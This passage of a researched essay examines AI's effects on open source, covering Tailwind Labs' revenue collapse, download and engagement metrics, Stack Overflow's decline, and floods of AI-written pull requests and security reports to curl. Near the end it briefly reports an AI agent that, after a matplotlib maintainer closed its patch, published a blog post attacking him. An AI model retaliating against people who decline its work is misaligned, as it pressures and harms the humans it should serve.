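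The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. Revenue peaked only a few months after ChatGPT came out. The chatbots of 2023 could write a simple form, so AI may have cost the company some sales from the start, but revenue had been falling for more than a year before coding agents became useful. Wathan told Tighten that about a year and a half earlier, which would be around mid-2024, he had asked online for a tool that could repeat an edit across a project's files, and that none existed.

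Market saturation explains the later part of the decline less well. New programmers keep entering the field, so sales in a saturated market should eventually level off, but Tailwind's were still dropping steadily in late 2025. Walling also knew of two to four other companies that sold components to programmers, and he had seen AI hurt them too. That is a tiny sample, but saturation of Tailwind's market can't explain why all of them were hurt.

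The effect of free competitors is harder to separate from that of AI. Several free component sets now work with Tailwind, including shadcn/ui and daisyUI, and Wathan says there were fewer free rivals when revenue peaked. A programmer who doesn't want to pay $299 can copy a free menu or ask an AI to generate one, and in both cases the company sees only a visit without a sale.

One experiment suggests that customers were sensitive to price. Around September 2024 the company raised the price from $299 to $399 for two weeks. Average daily revenue stayed the same, so about a quarter of the expected buyers must not have bought. That is what one would expect if many of them had an acceptable alternative, but the result doesn't show which alternative they chose. Casel also thought two weeks was a bit short for a test.

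My best guess is that market saturation and free competitors started the decline, and that AI kept it from levelling off, mostly by writing components. Nobody has published monthly sales or asked lost customers what they used instead, so it is uncertain how much each cause contributed.

### The lifetime licence

Joost de Valk, who had bought the licence several times for different companies, thought the company was heading for trouble even without AI. In *The Tailwind paradox* he argued that a lifetime licence is a liability because the seller is paid once, up front, but promises to keep updating the product forever. Only so many programmers use Tailwind and will pay $299 for components, so new sales must eventually run short. With subscriptions, a 40% drop in traffic would have slowed growth, but existing customers would have kept paying.

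Catalyst's history supports him. Wathan said the team worked on it for nine months to a year and saw no effect on revenue. Existing customers received it under the licence they already had, so it could only earn money by attracting new ones.

If Tailwind had sold subscriptions and a quarter of its 20,000 customers had renewed each year at $299, it would have earned roughly $1.5 million annually from renewals. At $100 a year, the same renewals would have brought in $500,000. Either amount would have helped a company of eight people.

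Wathan doubted that many customers would have renewed a subscription. They could subscribe for a month, download every template and cancel, then come back six months later for anything new. He thought fewer people would have bought the product, and that those who now generate components with AI would have cancelled anyway. Walling disagreed. He thought revenue from annual licences would have been lower during the boom but declined much more slowly. Wathan conceded that annual licences for teams could have made a substantial difference. Some companies had written to cancel subscriptions they didn't have.

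De Valk also guessed that the founders saw their early success as "enough" and didn't want to charge programmers every month. Wathan's own, less selfless explanation is that he expected Tailwind to go out of fashion, as programming tools tend to, and wanted to save as much profit as possible before then. He says the business did extremely well for its founders, so the lifetime price may have been a reasonable choice for them even though it left the company exposed.

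The licence made the drop in new sales more dangerous but did not cause it. A subscription business would also have lost new customers to AI, but it would have had more time to respond.

### Whether the business was already weak

Dries Buytaert, whose company Acquia sells hosting and other services for the open source publishing system Drupal, blamed the kind of product Tailwind sold. In *AI is a business model stress test*, he argued that AI had tested the business rather than killed it, and that the business failed the test. More generally, he argued that "AI commoditizes anything you can fully specify", including documentation, components and plugins, meaning that AI makes such things so easy to produce that people no longer pay much for them.

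He thinks operations are different because somebody has to keep doing work such as deploying software, watching for faults, and undoing bad releases. "You can't prompt 99.95% uptime on Black Friday", he wrote. Vercel gives away Next.js, a framework for building websites, and earns money by hosting the sites people build with it. Acquia does something similar with Drupal.

The email course and the falling conversion rate fit Buytaert's rule. A menu is easy to describe, and the result doesn't have to match the work of Tailwind's designers if the customer finds it good enough. But Buytaert's own account of the failure is mostly about missing visits. He says programmers stopped reading the documentation and the sales funnel broke. A hosting company would also suffer if nobody found out about it. Buytaert has an interest in his conclusion, because Acquia sells the kind of service he expects to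 keep its value. He also adds a "yet" when he says what AI can't do.

Tom Wilkie, chief technology officer of Grafana Labs, said in LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026) that AI was an excuse for not having built a successful business, and pointed out that open source companies often failed before AI too. Grafana gives away a limited version of its monitoring software and sells a hosted one, and fewer than 1% of its 25 million users pay.

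The obvious reply is that Tailwind had built a successful business. It made millions of dollars, paid its staff well and made its founders comfortable for life. As late as April 2025, Wathan called it "an insane business", meaning it as praise. Even Buytaert says the model worked for years. Staying profitable for that long is enough to justify having built the company.

This reply works better against Wilkie than against Buytaert or de Valk, who accept that the business made money but argue that it was fragile. A fragile business can do well for years until conditions change. Wilkie has a point about marketing, since the company relied on a single website to find customers. Its other attempts to earn money also failed, including a job board for which it could hardly sell any listings. But these weaknesses existed during the good years too, so they can't by themselves explain why sales fell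 when they did.

Buytaert also asks whether, in fairness, Tailwind should have received something from the AI companies that trained models on its documentation and on what its users had written. Those models now answer questions without sending anyone to the site. The question remains open even if Tailwind's business model was weak.

### Sponsors and the sale to Shopify

Within 48 hours of Wathan's account of the crisis, Vercel, Google AI Studio, Gumroad, Lovable and Macroscope had pledged support, according to Frontend Masters' *Supporting Open Source in 2026*. The top sponsorship tier cost $5,000 a month at the time, so five new sponsors at that level would have added $300,000 a year. Tailwind Labs' *Google AI Studio* page lists Google's tool as a partner and describes it as a way to build apps from a prompt. Lovable also sells an AI app builder, so some of the support came from companies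 whose products may have replaced Tailwind's components.

*Can Open Source Survive AI?* (2026) reports that by early February Wathan was describing the company's position as comfortable, given its smaller size and the new sponsors. In the Startups for the Rest of Us interview, published on 24 March, he said sponsorship alone now covered all the company's expenses. Sponsors got publicity on the website and could report bugs to the team more directly. Netflix and Vercel also worked with the team on features for version 4.2 of the framework as part of the paid partner programme.

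Wathan had avoided relying on sponsorship. He told Walling that he used to take "an irrational amount of pride" in funding open source from a real product, and hated the idea of depending on donations. He had since come to think sponsors got real value for their money. But he told Tighten that companies would cut sponsorship first in hard times, and he suspected that good publicity had attracted some of the new sponsors.

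He therefore kept looking for something to sell. The team started work on ui.sh, a product meant to help AI tools design better interfaces, and planned to charge a subscription for it. They were trying to earn money from people who used AI to write their pages, instead of competing with the AI. The company had little time to test the idea before it stopped selling ui.sh on 9 September, the day it announced the Shopify deal.

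Wathan wrote that "we'll no longer be trying to grow the business around Tailwind". He said he had always wanted to develop the framework as part of a real product, where the team would face the same problems as its users. Shopify was one of the first large companies to use Tailwind and depends heavily on it. The team will continue to lead the framework, which programmers now install more than 110 million times a week. According to Scott, the companies didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether Shopify paid for a valuable business or mainly hired a small team whose work it needed.

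Danjou expects maintainers to give up when the revenue disappears. At Tailwind, three engineers lost their jobs and the component business closed, but the framework kept its maintainers. Sponsors and then Shopify paid for the work because they used the code or wanted to be seen supporting it. Their funding didn't depend on programmers returning to the documentation. A less popular project might not attract such funding, and *Can Open Source Survive AI?* raises this doubt about sponsorship.

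### Which other projects share the risk

Tailwind Labs was not typical of open source. It had four engineers, an extremely popular framework, one main product and one place to advertise it. Most volunteer maintainers have nothing to sell, and most companies that pay people to write open source code don't depend on visitors to a documentation site for revenue. But projects that earn money in similar ways have reason to worry, and some have already noticed a change.

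Wathan told Tighten that Laracasts, which sells programming videos, was struggling to interest people in lessons on new features because they type less code by hand. He saw strong demand for lessons on working with AI, so a teaching business may be able to change its subject more easily than a component seller can change its product. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a member of the forum for Django, a Python web framework, worried that if fewer people read the documentation, Django would have less publicity to offer sponsors. The writer had no traffic figures for the site.

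Companies that sell hosting or extra features are safer for now. But Konstantin Vinogradov, an investor in open source projects, told LeadDev that AI agents may become able to build products on top of open source frameworks, which could threaten companies that give away a basic version and charge for the rest.

The table sorts the main ways of earning money by the two effects that hit Tailwind. The entries are rough judgements based on these accounts, not measurements.

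| How the project earns money | Does it need visitors? | Can AI replace what it sells? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Components, templates and themes | Yes | Largely |
| Programming courses and videos | Yes | Partly |
| Sponsors who want publicity | Yes | No, but the publicity loses value as visits fall |
| A free basic version with paid extras | Partly, to find new customers | Some of the extras, perhaps |
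| Hosting and operations | Partly, to find new customers | Much less so far |
| Wages from a company that uses the code | No | It sells nothing, but the employer may need fewer people |
| Nothing, because volunteers do the work | Not for income | It sells nothing |

Tailwind Labs was in the first row until September 2026, with some income from sponsors, and its maintainers are now in the sixth. The company's accounts are good evidence that a component business can collapse while its free framework thrives, but much weaker evidence about volunteers.

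## Whether usage rises while engagement falls

Visits to Tailwind's documentation fell by about 40% while use of the framework grew. Danjou sees the same pattern across open source: "Downloads go up. Everything that matters goes down." This could mean that maintainers hear from users less often per download or hear from fewer users in total.

Engagement per download has almost certainly fallen, but that matters less than a fall in total engagement. Automated systems now fetch libraries in huge numbers, and a build server that downloads a library 1,000 times a day adds to usage without adding any engagement. A maintainer who used to get ten useful bug reports a month and still gets ten has lost nothing, however fast downloads have grown. A fall in the total number of people who get in touch is much more likely to make a maintainer lose heart and quit.

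### What each measure counts

Nobody can watch all the users of a library, so researchers rely on the traces that users leave.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or distorts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads | Each time a program fetches the package from a registry | Includes repeat downloads by build servers and agents; misses copies that people get another way |
| Dependent projects | Public projects that list the library as something they need | Misses companies' private code; includes abandoned projects |
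| Documentation visits | Page loads on the project's own site | Usually only the site's owner sees them; misses people who get the same information from an AI |
| Public questions | Posts on sites such as Stack Overflow | Misses questions to colleagues, in chat groups or to an AI; many never reach the maintainer |
| Issues | Bug reports and requests filed with the project | Misses faults that users quietly work around; a person or an agent may have written them |
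| Stars | GitHub accounts that have bookmarked or endorsed the project | Misses most users; anyone can buy them |

Download counts are easy to misread. Many companies rebuild their programs automatically after every change, and each rebuild may fetch every library again. The company's programmers didn't pick most of those libraries, which are included because other libraries depend on them. The journalist Sam Learner reported in *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage* (2026) that the Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 packages.

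Danjou reports 240 million monthly downloads for tenacity, or about 93 per second. That is more than two a month for each of the roughly 100 million developers who used GitHub in early 2023, many of whom don't write Python, so most of the downloads must be automated.

Automated downloads are also hard to filter out. PyPI's logs record the package, its version, the time and the software that fetched it. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) removed downloads by known bots, mostly services that keep copies of the registry, and called the rest "human downloads". They then ran an experiment in which they used a script to raise the number of human downloads for some packages. Since the script's downloads counted as human, those of a coding agent that uses the standard installer presumably do too.

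Download counts can also be too low. The maintainers of curl estimate that people have installed its core library more than 20 billion times, according to Learner. It comes built into phones, cars and televisions, and package registries don't count those copies.

Even genuine growth in downloads may not mean that more people benefit from a library. After coding agents arrived, growth in new PyPI packages jumped to 23% a year, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, with no increase in total use. Agents could be building libraries into many programs that hardly anyone runs.

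### An experiment with bought stars

Stars look like a better measure of appreciation, since someone has to click a button. Shen and colleagues tested whether stars also influence use. They took 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had public code on GitHub. They assigned 100 to a treatment group and asked people in their own network to star them. They also bought 50 stars from an online shop for each of 25 randomly chosen packages in that group.

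Compared with the untreated packages, the median package gained 20 stars from the network alone and 69 when the researchers also bought stars. Most of these packages started with none. The researchers followed downloads until October and found no significant difference between the groups at any of the five dates they checked. The extra stars also had no detectable effect on forks (copies of a project, often made to change it), issues or pull requests.

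The script was part of a second experiment, which raised the median package's downloads from about 20 to about 100. Four months later, Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect on further downloads or project activity.

So stars can rise without downloads rising, and downloads can rise without anyone contacting the maintainer, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that uses one to measure the other. Real users' stars may still be related to real use. The packages were new and obscure, the increases were modest, and the researchers say their experiments were too small to detect subtle effects. They also ran the star experiment in 2023, before coding agents were choosing many libraries.

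One side result bears on Danjou's argument about ego. About a week after the experiment began, 37 of the 522 untreated projects (7%) had disappeared from public view, compared with 3 of the 100 treated ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra stars may have encouraged the owners. That would be a large effect for a few dozen stars from strangers, and a difference this size could easily be chance in samples this small.

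Stars are also very unevenly spread. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* reports that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories (project folders) have ever received one. More than nine in ten therefore have a star count of zero, which cannot fall.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* looks for Danjou's pattern in data on Tailwind. It plots Tailwind's weekly npm downloads alongside the number of new Stack Overflow questions tagged with its name, with the March 2025 average of each set to 100. Downloads rose steadily while questions fell.

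The fall in Stack Overflow questions about Tailwind is useful evidence because it is independent of Wathan's accounts, but it may have little to do with Tailwind. Programmers were abandoning Stack Overflow altogether, so questions about almost any tool would probably show the same decline. A better test would be whether questions about Tailwind fell faster than those about tools that AI assistants rarely recommend.

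There is good evidence that AI caused at least the early part of the decline across Stack Overflow as a whole. The economists cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. If programmers had been losing interest in such sites for some other reason, activity should have fallen on all of them. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than the comparison implied it would have been without ChatGPT.

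Danjou shortens this to a site that "lost 25% of its activity", but the 25% is the estimated effect of ChatGPT, and the raw fall could have been larger or smaller. He concedes that Stack Overflow was already shrinking. The comparison accounts for that too, provided that the other platforms show how Stack Overflow's activity would have changed without ChatGPT.

The later decline was much larger than 25%. Learner reports that programmers asked more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. *Can Open Source Survive AI?* reports that they asked fewer than 3,100 in December 2025, less than in the site's first month in 2008. By June 2026 the monthly figure was below 1,500, a fall of more than 98% in under four years.

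No comparison like the 2024 one seems to cover this later period, so the share of the decline due to AI is less certain. Some of the decline is probably self-reinforcing. The proportion of questions that get a response has halved from around 80%, according to Learner, and people have less reason to post when they are less likely to get an answer. Still, it is hard to think of a cause other than AI that could make posting fall this quickly.

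Stack Overflow's users mostly answered each other, and many of their questions were about a programming language or an error message rather than a particular library. Maintainers who never looked at the site may not have noticed the change, but those who followed the questions about their projects lost a way to see what confused people.

### Issues and pull requests

Issues and pull requests are better evidence because they go directly to the project. In *Humanity in Open Source* (2026), the JavaScript programmer James Garbutt counted both for five projects in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. The table doubles his 2026 counts to estimate the whole year.

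| Project | Issues, 2025 | Issues, 2026 (estimate) | Change | Pull requests, 2025 | Pull requests, 2026 (estimate) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VueUse | 234 | 158 | -32% | 507 | 536 | +6% |
| Nuxt | 1,378 | 954 | -31% | 1,634 | 2,916 | +78% |
| SvelteKit | 818 | 862 | +5% | 882 | 2,406 | +173% |
| Astro | 799 | 1,420 | +78% | 1,314 | 3,742 | +185% |
| clack | 53 | 106 | +100% | 160 | 212 | +33% |

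Garbutt concludes that most of these projects get no more issues than before, while all five get more pull requests. He thinks this is what one would expect if agents propose code without discussing it first.

Pull requests across the five projects are on course to more than double, from 4,497 to about 9,800. The change in issues is much less consistent. They fell clearly in two projects, barely changed in one, and rose steeply in two. The combined total is on course to rise by about 7%, from 3,282 to 3,500. Five projects chosen by one maintainer can't establish a trend for open source, but their maintainers are clearly still receiving issues and pull requests.

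They may be hearing from fewer people, though. Garbutt says no one can reliably tell which contributions came from agents working alone. Some of the extra pull requests also come from the projects' own maintainers, who use AI to work faster. A fall in issues could mean a library has matured and has fewer faults to report.

Estimates of AI's share of code changes vary widely with the method. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for explicit signs of AI involvement in changes to 5,682 heavily used projects. The share with such signs rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It was 4.13% for the first half of 2026, while the research firm RedMonk found under 1% when it looked for fewer kinds of sign in 15 large projects. Both figures are minimums, because many people use AI without declaring it.

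Larger studies broadly agree with Garbutt about pull requests. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) covers 294 widely used projects and finds that pull requests rose after 2025 while maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, 2026) examines who contributes to projects after they adopt coding agents and concludes that agents are changing the pattern of participation without displacing people.

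Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied projects whose developers had saved their chats with coding assistants in the public code. After the first recorded chat, projects tended to have more active contributors and to spread the work more evenly among them. A few people still did most of the communicating, and the share of pull requests that projects accepted didn't broadly fall. However, the 1,240 projects in the final sample had only 2,369 contributors in total, about two each. The study also covers developers who use AI to work on their own projects, whereas Danjou worries about people who use AI to avoid contact with someone else's project.

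Garbutt believes that projects now rarely gain new contributors, and he has seen friends leave open source. He gives no figures for this, and his best numbers come from an exception, a young project he works on called npmx. In its first 40 days, 224 people opened 1,412 pull requests and left 5,283 comments. He says people wrote almost all of it. Some projects evidently still attract many contributors, although a lively new community is not a typical library.

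### When AI recommends a library

The most direct test of Danjou's claim would track libraries that AI tools recommend and check whether their downloads rise while engagement falls. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, did something similar for GitHub's Copilot, an early AI tool. In October 2021 Copilot became available in more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. It fully supported Python and did not support R, a language popular in statistics.

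Batikas therefore compared 1,351 packages that exist in both Python and R. After Copilot spread, downloads of the Python packages rose 10.3% and forks rose 2.6% relative to the R versions. The number of new projects depending on the Python packages did not change significantly overall. It rose only among the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents, by about 0.2 new dependents a month.

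In this case, downloads and one form of engagement, forks, both rose. Forks rose more slowly, so there were roughly 7% fewer per download. This fits the mild version of Danjou's claim but counts against the alarming one.

It may not carry over to coding agents. The Copilot of 2021 suggested completions for code a person was typing, and that person still chose which libraries to use, which many users of agents don't do. Forks are also a limited sign of engagement, since someone can copy a project without ever speaking to its maintainer.

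Learner describes newer experiments with six coding models, run by the economists who wrote *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. By his account, they found that packages the models often recommended saw large increases in downloads, but the increases did not bring the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

If this holds up, it comes closer than anything yet to confirming Danjou's central claim. But Learner doesn't say how many packages the researchers examined, how large the increases were or how they measured engagement. The abstracts of the paper's January version and the later discussion-paper version describe a theoretical model and no experiments.

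The researchers would need to show whether engagement fell, stayed level or grew more slowly than downloads, because only a fall would leave maintainers worse off than before. They would also need to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of popularity. Batikas found that models like Copilot's suggested the most relied-on quarter of packages 2.33 times as often as others. Thousands of programs already use such packages, and automated rebuilds could increase their downloads even if no model mentioned them. A convincing study would compare equally popular packages that the models recommend at different rates.

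### When a lost question is a saving

If Eghbal is right that maintainers' attention is scarce, maintainers benefit from no longer getting some of the questions that Danjou counts as losses. Suppose a maintainer gets 100 questions a month and spends ten minutes on each. If the documentation already answers 90 of them, an AI that handles those 90 saves the maintainer 15 hours a month, and the project loses very little.

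But of the other ten questions, perhaps two reveal a real fault, and one comes from someone who would eventually have helped run the project. If AI answers these ten as well, the maintainer saves less than two more hours and loses most of what made the questions worth reading. The numbers are invented, but they show why a 90% fall in questions could help a project while a 100% fall could hurt it.

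Early chatbots probably removed mostly the easy questions. Agents can deal with harder ones, but an agent that runs into a bug in a library may also write a workaround, so that neither the user nor the maintainer learns about the bug. Garbutt also describes the opposite, where a blocked agent automatically opens an issue or pull request with the library. Nobody seems to know how often each happens.

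Stack Overflow's decline saved maintainers little work, because other users had been writing most of the answers. But programmers lost a public record. A Stack Overflow answer helped everyone who later searched for the same problem, while an AI assistant's answer usually helps only the person who asked. Learner notes that Stack Overflow posts also became important training data for the models that replaced the site.

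Some of the most valuable contact hardly shows up in any count. Garbutt gives the example of Changesets, a tool for managing software releases that one person maintained almost alone from 2021 to 2024. A third major version, planned since about 2021, had made little progress. Two newcomers started contributing in late 2024 and stayed, and the version came out. A project could lose hundreds of routine questions without harm, but without those two people Changesets might not have moved forward.

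Danjou's follow-up, where he writes that he loved the "bug reports that turned into conversations", suggests that he would agree about what matters most. A chart of total issues can't show how many such reports a maintainer still gets.

### Which kinds of engagement have fallen

People now ask far fewer questions in public, and AI is very probably the main reason. Documentation visits have fallen at Tailwind, but hardly any other project publishes its traffic, so we don't know whether that is typical. This gap is serious because Danjou's basic example of lost contact is an agent reading the documentation for a user.

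Pull requests have clearly risen. Issues have gone up in some projects and down in others, and the available studies don't find that human contributors have disappeared. Contact between people may still have fallen, since an agent could have written the issue or the code. But Danjou is wrong that engagement "is gone" if that refers to the issues and pull requests maintainers receive.

His argument about ego relies on the kinds of engagement with the least data. Nobody appears to have tracked thank-you messages, blog posts praising a library's design, or the number of users who would once have reported a fault and now let an agent work around it. Counting the accounts that write to a project each month, and checking by hand how many are agents, would help more than another chart of downloads.

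Danjou could start testing whether usage rises while engagement falls with the tenacity library. He puts its 240 million downloads under a heading that includes the phrase "zero feedback", but he gives no figures for feedback, and in the text below he only considers what would happen "if users stop showing up".

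## Bug reports and code contributions written by AI

Some maintainers have the opposite of the problem Danjou describes. They receive more bug reports and pull requests than they can comfortably read, and people now use AI to write many of them. The rise in pull requests that Garbutt counted is a mild example. The curl project, which Danjou presents as overwhelmed by AI-generated noise, got so many security reports in 2026 that its maintainers stopped accepting them for a month.

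In a companion post, *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou treats this flood as part of the same story, arguing that unwanted pull requests are where AI's extraction of value from open source "hits the ground". A maintainer can lose the users who used to say thank you and also gain strangers who send more work. But more contact with people would ease the shortage of thanks and worsen the shortage of time.

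### Why cheap writing makes review a burden

A contribution helps a maintainer if it is worth more than the time it takes to deal with. A clear report of a real fault might take ten minutes to read and save hours of searching, while a patch that looks right but isn't can take up an afternoon and be useless.

Writing a patch used to take effort, which limited the number maintainers received and suggested that the sender had studied the code and meant well. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a February 2026 post by its open source director Ashley Wolf, calls this friction a natural but imperfect filter. Anyone can now generate a pull request in seconds, but a person still has to check it. Danjou says a pull request used to be a gift and is now an invoice. He reckons a person could send perhaps five careless ones a day, and an agent 500.

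He also cites an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, who works on AI development tools, that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If each takes 20 minutes to assess (an assumed figure), the maintainer spends more than three hours for every useful change. A maintainer whose own agent could produce that change in an hour would save time by ignoring all ten. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part, and closed his project to outside pull requests.

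Maintainers dealt with poor contributions long before AI. GitHub notes that the browser maker Mozilla and the desktop project GNOME built formal systems for filtering bug reports, and that automated scanners were already producing many doubtful warnings. AI has made the problem much larger.

### Security reports to curl

Daniel Stenberg has led curl since the 1990s. For seven years the project ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding security flaws. Danjou puts the total payout at over $100,000. In 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the security reports were AI-generated junk, often describing flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%, and at one point seven reports arrived in 16 hours. The rest weren't all junk, since many honest reports describe ordinary bugs that pose no security risk.

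Stenberg also saw the value of AI early on. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news site as saying that Stenberg knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. In a talk covered in Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), he said language models sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed.

The project shut down the bounty on 1 February 2026. It also moved its security reports off HackerOne, a site for handling them, but returned in March. According to Stenberg's April post, which API Evangelist (2026) republished, the reports changed from then on and junk was no longer a problem. But the number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports that week, one of them accurate, and put the rate for 2026 at a little over double the 2025 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026),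 which summarises the April post, gives a confirmation rate of about 15 to 16%.

In May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that the quality of the reports was far higher than ever before, and that his wife had for the first time said she was concerned about his working hours.

Ending curl's bounty may have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of payment. But maintainers of dozens of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend in a poll that daily.dev mentions. curl's decision can't explain the trend in those projects, so better AI models were probably the main cause.

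The reports revealed serious problems. In October, curl released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The worst, which an Anthropic researcher found with the company's new scanner, could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would have been a record, but by November the team had confirmed 81.

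Fixing real flaws was exhausting too. The maintainers took all of July off from security reports, and Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relief within days. They reviewed waiting pull requests, improved the documentation, and remembered "why we do Open Source and how fun it is". He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although it didn't lead any worried company to buy a support contract.

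The relief didn't last. From 26 October the project required people to file reports of less serious security problems in public, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that "we aim to not drown".

Ten days later, Anthropic's scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the team had asked to join the scheme. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, though most were less dangerous than claimed. Three others weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The team still had 11 to deal with when Stenberg wrote.

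Danjou's 20% figure was out of date by the end of 2026. Stenberg wrote that autumn that junk reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI to some extent. Danjou published his essay in February, just before this change, so he had good reason to describe the reports as noise. He was right that AI was overwhelming curl's maintainers, but most of the reports are now accurate. Stenberg considers these a much harder problem than the junk, since he can't ignore a real vulnerability even if an AI found it.

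Other projects have had similar experiences. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month in summer 2026. He found that about 75% of them contained something that needed attention.

Stenberg also noticed that users report a problem because curl did something they didn't expect, while an AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would. A maintainer can use such a report to improve the code without learning anything about what users need.

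### How projects and GitHub responded

On 13 February 2026, GitHub added two settings that let maintainers switch off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Danjou called this a kill switch and compared it to bolting the front door because you can't build a better lock.

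A less drastic option followed in June. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a project can now limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. Pull requests from AI agents count towards the person's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said enthusiastic users were already sending too many near-identical pull requests before AI made it worse. On 29 June GitHub let projects restrict bug reports in the same way (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). GitHub also sells a coding agent, so it profits from some of the activity it helps maintainers limit.

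Projects have chosen very different rules:

- **Ladybird**, a new web browser, stopped accepting public pull requests in June. Its founder, Andreas Kling, wrote that a substantial patch no longer implies substantial effort, and that the people who change the browser must answer for the consequences.
- **Ghostty**, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and puts their names on a list it shares with other projects.
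- **Zig**, a programming language, forbids the use of language models for issues, pull requests and comments.
- **Linux** welcomes AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads it, told objectors in July that they could start their own version or walk away.

Strict rules can keep out useful work. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, is written in Zig, and its developers made their own version of Zig that compiles Bun four times faster. They said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig, citing Zig's ban on AI-written contributions, although a Zig developer replied that the project had other reasons for not accepting it. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most.

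Refusing a contribution can also expose a maintainer to public criticism. Danjou describes an AI agent that sent a patch to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The maintainer closed it because the project had reserved that task for people. The agent then looked up the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post calling him insecure and territorial.

### What studies of agents' pull requests found

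Maintainers accept far more agent-written code than the one-in-ten estimate suggests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, covering the period up to November 2025. Five coding agents had written 9,428 of them, or about 4%. The projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, but the rate varied greatly by agent.

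| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |
| All, each counted once | 9,428 | 7,293 | 77% |

Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the total, and without it the acceptance rate falls to about 55%. Agents worked most often on documentation, updates to the libraries a project depends on, and tests. Maintainers were less likely to merge code that added new functions, which requires more knowledge of the project.

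These rates probably look so much better than Portilla Edo's estimate mainly because of who sent the pull requests. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points out that developers who often work on a project open many of its agent-written pull requests. A maintainer merging a colleague's Codex-written code isn't dealing with a stranger's unchecked patch. The 77% is therefore weak evidence about what happens when outsiders send AI-written code.

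Acceptance rates also vary widely with a project's history. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their previous agent-written pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may welcome agents more, or their regular developers may use them more carefully.

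It is fairer to compare the same developers' work with and without an agent. Farrag describes a study in which Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code. They found that projects merged its pull requests less often than those the developers had written themselves.

Acceptance rates also don't show how much work a maintainer did. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects merged 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests. Only 54.9% of the merged ones had no further changes, so fewer than half of all those submitted were merged unchanged.

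Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with the same number by people. Pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin drew more comments than people's, while those from Codex drew fewer. Projects merged the agents' work at least as quickly as people's, and it was no more likely to introduce bugs. But the comparison leaves out rejected pull requests, which take up maintainers' time without contributing any code.

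Studies that Farrag summarises suggest that maintainers often spend little time on agents' pull requests that fail. In one study, most rejected agent pull requests closed without any comment on the code. In another, reviewers often abandoned them. Maintainers may still have read the code first, and nobody has measured that time. Farrag himself studied whether reviewers have to point agents to existing code more often than they do people. Among 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project, and he found no convincing difference from people's pull requests.

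Most of this evidence describes 2025 or projects where insiders use agents. It is evidence against treating all agent-written code as junk, but it doesn't show that strangers' AI-written pull requests are harmless.

### Whether AI's help replaces people

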